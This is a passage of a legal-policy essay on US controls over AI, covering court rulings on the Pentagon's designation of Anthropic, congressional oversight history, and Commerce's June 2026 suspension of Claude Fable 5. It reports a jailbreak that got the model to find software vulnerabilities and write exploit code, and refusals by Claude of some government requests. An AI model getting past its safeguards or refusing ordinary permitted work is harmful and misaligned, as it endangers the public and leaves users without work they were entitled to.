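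The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but Lin noted that the same was true of many software suppliers.

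She also found that the Pentagon had not followed the statute's safeguards. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. His letters to Congress left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post, had written this one.

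Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. The memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, so he is unlikely to have thought the company was a saboteur.

She also held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no hearing first. She relied on *Ralls* and *Hesai* for the second holding, and found no emergency that could excuse delaying the hearing. The government controlled when any new version of Claude went into use, so it had time to let the company reply.

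Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors was the easiest part of the case, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. The government argued that the judge should therefore not treat his post announcing the ban as a real order. She disagreed, because companies had good reason to obey it. If courts couldn't review orders that officials had no power to give, an order with no legal basis would be harder to challenge than one with some.

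Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, because a claim that a president has gone beyond a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim, and the company had mentioned the contracting statutes only in passing. The loss mattered little, since Anthropic could still sue the agencies that carried out the order. On the constitutional claims, Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon and every other agency in the case that had begun to comply with the order. She cancelled the designation and decided to issue a permanent injunction, but left every agency free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

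### The D.C. Circuit ruling

A month later Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under section 4713, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion.

The majority's argument about the definition runs as follows:

1. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design so as to deny or manipulate its use.
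2. People can manipulate something without meaning harm. The word can simply mean to arrange or control.
3. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which shapes how the product works.
4. Claude had refused requests from government users before, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would refuse again when soldiers needed it.

On this reading, Anthropic's motive doesn't matter. The judges had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the California ruling's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252 required a hostile purpose, but Congress had used broader words in 2018.

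Judge Karen Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. According to the National Law Review, she applied the rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would limit it to deliberate subversion or deception. A broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced, in good faith, a lawful restriction that officials disliked.

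Both readings have support in the text. The majority can explain why Congress changed the wording between the two statutes. Henderson's reading gives that change less weight, but she can explain why Congress mentioned sabotage and malice, which would be nearly redundant if "manipulate" were as broad as the majority says. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

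The consequences of a broad definition favour Henderson. The National Law Review points out that an online software service can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, which would "deny" the government its use. Most developers also train their AI models to refuse some requests. If all these companies are supply chain risks, the definition covers almost every supplier, and the only real limit is that the government must find that exclusion is necessary and that no lesser measure would be enough.

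The majority applied that requirement lightly. It let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over the cost and delay of checking each system that used Claude. Anthropic objected that the designation branded it a threat to the country, which ending a contract would not have done. The judges doubted this, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. They also thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt its reputation as much.

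### Where the two rulings conflict

The different definitions explain why one designation fell and the other stood, and they made different facts important. Lin was looking for a risk of secret sabotage, and the Pentagon's control over installed models is a good answer to that. It is a weaker answer to the D.C. Circuit's concern, because a model that nobody has tampered with can still refuse an order. Testing can catch many refusals in advance, but it can't cover every situation a soldier might face.

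The courts also read the same incidents differently. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that Claude refused some of its requests in 2025. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, while the majority in Washington counted refusals by Claude as support for the Pentagon's fear. An Anthropic executive had also asked about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin saw this as a question on which the company took no further action, and its chief executive had told the Pentagon that he did not object. The majority thought it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

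But the definitions can't explain the disagreement over the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Michael's memorandum supports both views, since he complains in it about both the contract terms and the company's hostility "through the press". The contract dispute is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but a poor one of why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. Lin considered that order, but it was not part of the designation that the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

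They also disagreed about timing. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to act at once and could hear Anthropic afterwards. In April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the lawsuit, it had weighed the limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A war is a better reason for haste than the one the Pentagon gave in *Hesai*. But the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so it is harder to see why officials couldn't wait a week or two for Anthropic's written reply.

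According to Anthropic's petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority also held that the Pentagon's procedural failures were harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Five weeks earlier, other judges of the same court had refused to make the same assumption in Hesai's case. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, so the majority may well have been right about him. But companies most need the right to a hearing when an official has already made up his mind, and the majority's reasoning would weaken the right in those cases by letting that fact excuse a missing hearing.

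### Further review

The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of military contracts. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude, and it doesn't revive Hegseth's wider ban. Contractors still have to work out which uses are barred. One unclear case, from the National Law Review, is an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports a military contract only indirectly.

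On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

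That is hard to accept when the majority's definition could cover ordinary commercial software. The tension with *Hesai* is another reason for the full court to rehear the case, since one purpose of full-court rehearings is to keep a court's decisions consistent. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the designation remained in force.

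## How Congress created, checked and changed the four regimes

Congress wrote the statutes behind national-security controls and can rewrite them, so it can consider whether a control is wise, which judges rarely do. It can define in statute what is controlled, order officials to review their rules or report on them, set an expiry date, or threaten a new law. Some of these tools have worked much better than others. A report helps only if someone in Congress can act on it, and an expiry date does little if the president can continue the control under another statute.

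### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

When Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission broad powers over nuclear information in 1946, it also created an unusually strong committee to supervise it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party. The Act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The commissioners therefore had to report their activities, including secret ones, without being asked, while most agencies could wait for Congress to ask.

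The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to the floor of both chambers, whereas joint committees of Congress usually only study a subject. The House and the Senate therefore generally received their nuclear legislation from the same 18 people. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission needed an authorising act, which the committee drafted, before it could build anything large. Congress extended that requirement to the commission's whole budget in 1963. The commission also had to send the committee agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries, then wait 30 days while the committee considered them.

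Long-serving committee members learned enough to argue with the commission's experts, but they also came to share the commission's goals and sometimes wanted to go further. They pressed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and civilian reactors. They had little reason to ask whether the commission kept too much secret, since they could see the secrets. Most other members of Congress couldn't, and had to take the committee's word.

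By the 1970s critics of nuclear power complained that the committee promoted the industry it was supposed to supervise. Congress split up the commission in 1974 over a similar conflict. In 1977 both chambers took away the committee's power over legislation and then abolished the committee. Its work went to several committees in each chamber, including those for the armed services, energy and foreign affairs. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must still keep those committees fully and currently informed, but no single committee is responsible for the whole subject.

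Congress could not give a new joint committee the power to cancel executive decisions, which lawmakers once claimed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress must instead pass a law, which the president can veto. A committee can still insist on being told about a decision in advance.

### Definitions and reviews

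Congress has the most control when it defines in the statute what is restricted, but its mistakes then also last longest. It has barely changed the definition of Restricted Data since 1946. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the change regrets it and says it encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts and advertise them as free of American controls.

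He was arguing against new limits on AI chips, so he had a reason to choose that example, and the American satellite industry had other troubles at the time. But because the control was set by statute, officials who thought it was failing could not lift it until Congress gave the decision back to the president in January 2013, more than 14 years later. By contrast, President Clinton had taken commercial encryption off the same weapons list with a single order.

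For select agents, Congress let officials decide what to list but required them to review the list at least every two years. The 2002 Act passed the House by 425 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0. The health department's first rule took effect before the department had answered the public's comments, partly because the Act gave it 180 days to issue the rule.

The review duty is weakened by the lack of consequences for departments that are late. The most recent review took more than four years from first notice to final rule. Congress has also been slow, taking 14 years to fix the outdated cross-reference that had let a man accused of possessing ricin go free.

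The Act also requires a yearly report to Congress on thefts, losses and accidental releases, but the report can include only incidents that laboratories have noticed. In 2015 it emerged that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing it had killed the spores. A House committee held hearings, and two years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, pointed to a conflict of interest because the agencies that inspect select agent laboratories also run some of them. Congress probably learned more from the hearings and the audit than from the yearly reports, but only after the anthrax had been sent out.

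### Export controls without an export statute

Congress put an expiry date in its export statutes to make each administration justify its controls. According to Cremean, controls on commercial goods date from the Second World War, and Congress tightened them in the Cold War and loosened them afterwards. In the 1990s members still agreed that the country needed controls, but not on how strict they should be. Some wanted the Defense Department to have more say over licences, while others, with exporters in their districts, wanted fewer licence requirements and faster decisions. They could not agree on a new statute, and the old one expired.

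| Period | Legal basis for Commerce's export controls |
|---|---|
| 1979 to August 1994 | Export Administration Act, with some shorter lapses |
| August 1994 to November 2000 | Emergency economic powers |
| November 2000 to August 2001 | Export Administration Act, which Congress briefly revived |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | Emergency economic powers |
| Since August 2018 | Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) |

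The controls therefore rested on a declared emergency for about 23 of the last 24 years before ECRA. The emergency powers act is meant for an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, but the trigger here was Congress's failure to renew a law. Presidents renewed the emergency every year, and Congress ignored another statute requiring each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency. Congress came closest to passing a replacement on September 6, 2001, when the Senate approved a new export statute by 85 votes to 14. The terrorist attacks came five days later, and the House never passed a version.

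The law's expiry left the export rules in force but weakened the punishment for breaking them. Exporters still needed the same licences and noticed little difference. But the fines available under the emergency law were too small to deter a large company until Congress raised them in 2007. Commerce's investigators also lost their own police powers and had to borrow them from the US Marshals Service.

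Congress enacted ECRA as part of the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2019 (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The act gives the controls a "permanent statutory basis", according to a Congressional Research Service summary reproduced on the website Congress Docket. The controls therefore no longer rely on emergencies, but no administration has to ask Congress to renew them.

In exchange, Congress kept some rights to information. Commerce must report every year on how it uses the act. It must also give otherwise confidential licensing records to a responsible committee if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks for them. The committee can publish them only if the full committee decides that keeping them secret would be against the national interest.

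### The encryption bills

In 1996 members of both parties tried to end the encryption controls by statute. Senator Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, introduced Pro-CODE, and Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, introduced the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act. Both bills would have lifted export controls on widely available encryption and stopped the government from requiring key recovery, a way for officials to gain access to encrypted messages.

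Neither became law. In 1997 the Senate Commerce Committee set Pro-CODE aside for a bill much closer to the administration's policy. SAFE went through five House committees that year, which produced versions that contradicted each other:

| House committee, 1997 | What it did with SAFE |
|---|---|
| Judiciary | Approved it largely as Goodlatte wrote it |
| International Relations | Approved it and rejected an amendment to keep stricter export controls |
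| National Security | Rewrote it to preserve export controls |
| Intelligence | Rewrote it to require key recovery in products sold inside the United States |
| Commerce | Rejected a similar requirement and approved a version closer to Goodlatte's |

The Intelligence Committee's version went further than the Clinton administration's official position that domestic key recovery should be voluntary. The fight in Congress could therefore have produced tighter rules than those SAFE's supporters wanted to abolish. House leaders never brought any version to a vote.

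Goodlatte tried again in 1999 and attracted 258 cosponsors, well over half the House. In the Senate, John McCain, who had backed the stricter bill in 1997, sponsored one to relax the controls. On September 16 the administration announced that it would let companies sell encryption of any strength to most buyers. The policy took effect the following January.

The timing suggests that the bills mattered, and so does McCain's change of mind, since the administration had lost an important ally. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. Even if all of SAFE's cosponsors had held firm, they would have been 32 votes short, and the House Armed Services Committee had again rewritten the bill in July to keep the controls. The administration also had other reasons to relax the controls. It had been making exceptions since before 1999, an appeals court had ruled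 for Daniel Bernstein in May, and researchers had counted hundreds of foreign encryption products in June.

The bills probably hastened the change more than they caused it. They also gave the administration a reason to act before Congress did. A statute would have limited its discretion, whereas a rule let it keep its technical reviews and tighten the controls again later on its own authority.

### Foreign investment after each scandal

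Congress has rewritten the law on foreign investment mostly in response to particular purchases.

| Law | Event behind it | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Exon-Florio amendment, 1988 | Fujitsu's attempt to buy Fairchild Semiconductor | The president can block a deal |
| Byrd amendment, 1992 | A French state-controlled company's bid for an American missile maker | Closer investigation of buyers that a foreign government controls |
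| Foreign Investment and National Security Act (FINSA), 2007 | Dubai Ports World's purchase of port operations | A statutory basis for CFIUS, and regular reports to Congress |
| Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), 2018 | Chinese investment in American technology companies | Review of some investments that don't give control |

Senator James Exon's first draft would have let the president block purchases that threatened "essential commerce" as well as national security. Congress removed the phrase after the Reagan administration objected, but left national security undefined, so later presidents could apply much the same economic test it had rejected.

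The power to block deals was also temporary at first, because Congress had attached it to the Defense Production Act, which needs periodic renewal. When that act lapsed in October 1990, the president had no authority under section 721 for about ten months. Unlike the export controls, the power had no obvious substitute. Congress made it permanent in 1991.

In 2006 Dubai Ports World, owned by the government of Dubai, bought a British company that ran terminals at several American ports. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) cleared the purchase after its initial 30-day review. Many members of Congress learned of it from the news, and some argued that the 1992 amendment had required a longer investigation because a foreign government controlled the buyer. CFIUS had read the amendment as making that investigation optional when no department saw a danger. President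 Bush threatened to veto any bill that stopped the deal. On March 8 the House Appropriations Committee voted 62 to 2 to stop it anyway, and the next day the company promised to give up the American terminals.

The purchase may not have been dangerous, because the Coast Guard and the customs service would have stayed in charge of port security whoever ran the terminals. Congress had a stronger legal complaint, because the 1992 wording was ambiguous and the committee had chosen the reading that meant less work. In FINSA, Congress required the committee to investigate such buyers unless senior officials certify that the deal will do no harm. The committee must also notify Congress when it finishes a case and publish a yearly report. Most of what outsiders know about its work comes from these reports.

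Concern built up more slowly before FIRRMA. Chinese investors were buying small stakes in technology start-ups, and the committee had no power to review these purchases because they gave the investors access to research but not control. An early draft would also have let the committee review American companies' joint ventures abroad. Large technology companies objected that this duplicated export controls. Congress dropped the idea and instead told Commerce to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" under ECRA, which was part of the same defence act as FIRRMA. Because of that bargain, the committee's list of critical technologies depends heavily on Commerce's.

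### Congress and AI exports

Rented computing power has exposed a gap in that arrangement. Commerce had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the customer. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced AI chip could therefore rent time on one in a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

The bill to close the gap would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets Commerce control. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The bill would apply only where the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. A House committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January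 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as the law firm Latham & Watkins reported, and has not become law.

The bill would require Commerce to keep one committee in each chamber "fully and currently informed", a phrase borrowed from 1946, of any planned rule on remote access, including the risk it addressed, how the rule would reduce that risk, and how it might affect the economy. But the bill says Commerce would not need the committees' approval. The committees would also lack the Joint Committee's power over the budget.

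In November Commerce issued a rule on remote access without waiting for the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether ECRA allows all of it. Commerce had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. The bill's supporters in the House thought so too. Mike Lawler, its sponsor, said that export controls "do not apply to remote access". If that was right in January, Commerce has claimed a power that Congress has considered but not yet granted.

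Commerce describes the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It says that an October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, because that rule barred exports of chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls Commerce's claims about past arrangements "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A lawyer openly mocks the same claim in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), because companies had built data centres believing the rentals were legal.

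Most of the rule is probably lawful. It limits where chips may go and what their owners may do with them, and ECRA plainly covers the export of goods for a forbidden use. Commerce has a weaker case for controlling chips that are already installed, because it has to treat a change to a forbidden use as a transfer within the country, even if no chip moves. The unfinished bill is only modest evidence against that reading, since legislators often vote to make a doubtful power certain. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Commerce's old advice is stronger evidence against the reading, because it concerned what the existing rules meant.

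A court may never settle the question. ECRA bars the ordinary claim that an agency misread its statute, though a company that Commerce prosecuted could raise the point in its defence. Because Commerce acted under the existing law, it also didn't have to tell Congress about the economic effects, a duty the bill would have imposed. BIS, the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS 2026). The council's staff work for the president and seldom testify to Congress, so the committees responsible for export controls may find it hard to question the people who drafted the rule.

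Congress now usually legislates on exports through the defence authorisation act, because it passes that act every year. The act for fiscal 2026 limited American investment in Chinese technology, as MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reported. Negotiators left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling abroad. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had lobbied against it with White House support.

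The act for fiscal 2027 may go much further. The House passed its version in July without comparable chip provisions. In November a scandal over suspected Chinese spying around Nvidia's chief executive strengthened support for them in both parties. By early December the leaders and committee chairs had agreed to add three bills to the final text, according to unnamed sources in Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

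- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions on remote access, which could settle much of the argument about Commerce's authority.
- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment. American officials would negotiate with allies first and then impose the controls on foreign companies.

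Negotiators had not released the text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The terms may also have changed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the chip ban in an updated draft as permanent.

An earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act would have let Congress block individual export licences by joint resolution, the procedure it already has for arms sales. A House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, also required 30 days' notice to Congress before Commerce approved certain licences.

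The notice might prove more useful than the resolution. On November 19 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then, so with timely notice Congress could have objected before any chip left. Blocking a licence is harder because the president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one. Democrats will control the new Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, Democrats would still need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

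## Export controls on AI models and computing power

The government has applied export controls to frontier AI more directly than the other three instruments. Commerce first restricted chips, then wrote a rule on model weights that it never enforced. In June 2026 it restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models over the internet, although the models stayed on servers in the United States. That November it restricted the rental of chips in foreign data centres.

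### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the best American models and the chips to train them. The rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips some of them could buy. It also added an entry for model weights to Commerce's control list.

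The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single calculation such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of words or word fragments in the training text. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion fragments, would just pass the threshold:

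6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26.

Before training starts, developers can estimate how much computing power they will use, so they know whether they will need a licence. But a threshold based on computing power doesn't measure what a model can do, and a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model below it.

The rule exempted published weights because nobody can contain them once people have downloaded them. So a company could have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

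Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. When Commerce decided to restrict a model in June 2026, it had abandoned the only published rule written for restricting models.

### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency's director would use classified tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model qualified and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. They could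 also work with officials to choose those partners.

These tests should be a better guide to danger than a count of training operations, because they measure what a model can do. But a developer can't check the result for itself and has to ask the government, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

In section 3(c), Trump stated that nothing in that part of the order authorized mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later Commerce required a licence for two of them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that this conflicted with the administration's stated approach. That is a fair criticism of policy, but the licence requirement was legally compatible with the order. Section 3(c) only stops officials from using the order as authority for licensing, and section 5 preserves their existing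 powers, so Commerce could still use any it had under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

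Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

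On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied "until further notice", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in California.

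Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans in the United States, whom the letter did not cover. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on nationality, presumably so it can comply with such an order without cutting off every user.

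More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government that Sunday to lift the restrictions. On Monday, June 15, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and the two sides kept talking almost daily. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

The only known lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, an American Anthropic customer with employees in Canada. The company sued on June 23, saying it had a contractual right to use Fable and had built its platform around it. It argued that Commerce had gone beyond ECRA and the president's emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

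On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 American institutions on an approved list, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI had said publicly that government reviews of this kind weren't sustainable.

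Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for releasing models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal. Legion had dropped its claims by July 7, according to Sawicki (2026), so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

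### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the problem was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested could write the same code to exploit the one flaw. If that is right, Chinese intelligence officers who lost access to Fable could still do the same work with a Chinese model. Encryption exporters made the same argument about foreign availability in the 1990s, but Anthropic had no public process in which to make it.

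Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes it hard to see why the department needed to stop all public use of Fable because of this report alone.

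But Anthropic's tests concern one technique, and officials had reason to worry about the next one. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was the same model with safeguards, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of its hacking abilities. Nobody had found one by the end of June, but an official who had just learned of a small gap on a Friday afternoon could not know how soon someone would.

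Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case that, if officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. That justifies an order lasting a few days. It is weaker grounds for keeping Fable offline through two weeks of almost daily meetings, unless those meetings revealed something worse that neither side has disclosed.

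The government may have had another concern about Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. An order about that company would have been much narrower than the one Lutnick issued.

Suspicion of the government's motives was understandable. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk months earlier, Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restrictions, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still thought the letter had a more plausible legal basis than the Pentagon's designation. He wrote three days after the shutdown, before the letter's text was public.

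### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on a section of ECRA and a section of Commerce's regulations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), Commerce may place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The power suits frontier AI, but two models released three days before Lutnick's order could not have gone through the public comment process that ECRA requires for such technologies. The word "interim" suggests that Congress expected Commerce sometimes to act before a full rule was ready, so the government could argue that the controls did not have to wait for that process. That argument is reasonable if the control has an end date or Commerce starts the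 process promptly, but Lutnick's order was open-ended.

The other power, in 15 CFR 744.22, lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the items will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners, whereas earlier "is informed" letters typically named particular foreign customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

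The best argument for that breadth is that anyone can pass on a model's output. A Russian officer who can't open an account can ask a friend in Germany to type the questions, so a licence requirement limited to Russia would be easy to avoid. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for its fears about foreign intelligence services.

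The letter left Americans at home free to use both models, so a foreigner could just as easily have an American friend type the questions. It also stopped a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from working on the safeguards that worried the government. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence use he had in mind. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether requiring a licence for a German hospital would reduce the risk.

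### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both powers apply only to exports and similar transfers of controlled items. Commerce therefore needed an argument like this:

1. Fable 5 is software or technology that the export rules cover.
2. When a foreign person sends Fable a prompt and gets an answer, Anthropic sends the model abroad or releases it to that person.
3. No exemption applies, such as the one for published software.
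4. Anthropic therefore exports Fable each time it answers a foreign person.

The claim that Commerce's export rules cover Fable is fairly easy to defend if "Fable" means the model's weights. The rules apply to almost all software and technology located in the United States, even if it is on no control list. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. Lutnick's letter was less precise because it covered the "models". Mayer Brown says this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't say what that item was.

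The claim that answering a prompt transfers the model is much weaker. The weights never leave the server, and the user gets only text. Commerce advised companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, and all three were still on its website in June 2026. It also explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal something about the technology, so the mere possibility of access isn't enough.

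The answer depends on what the foreign person receives:

| What Anthropic does | What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
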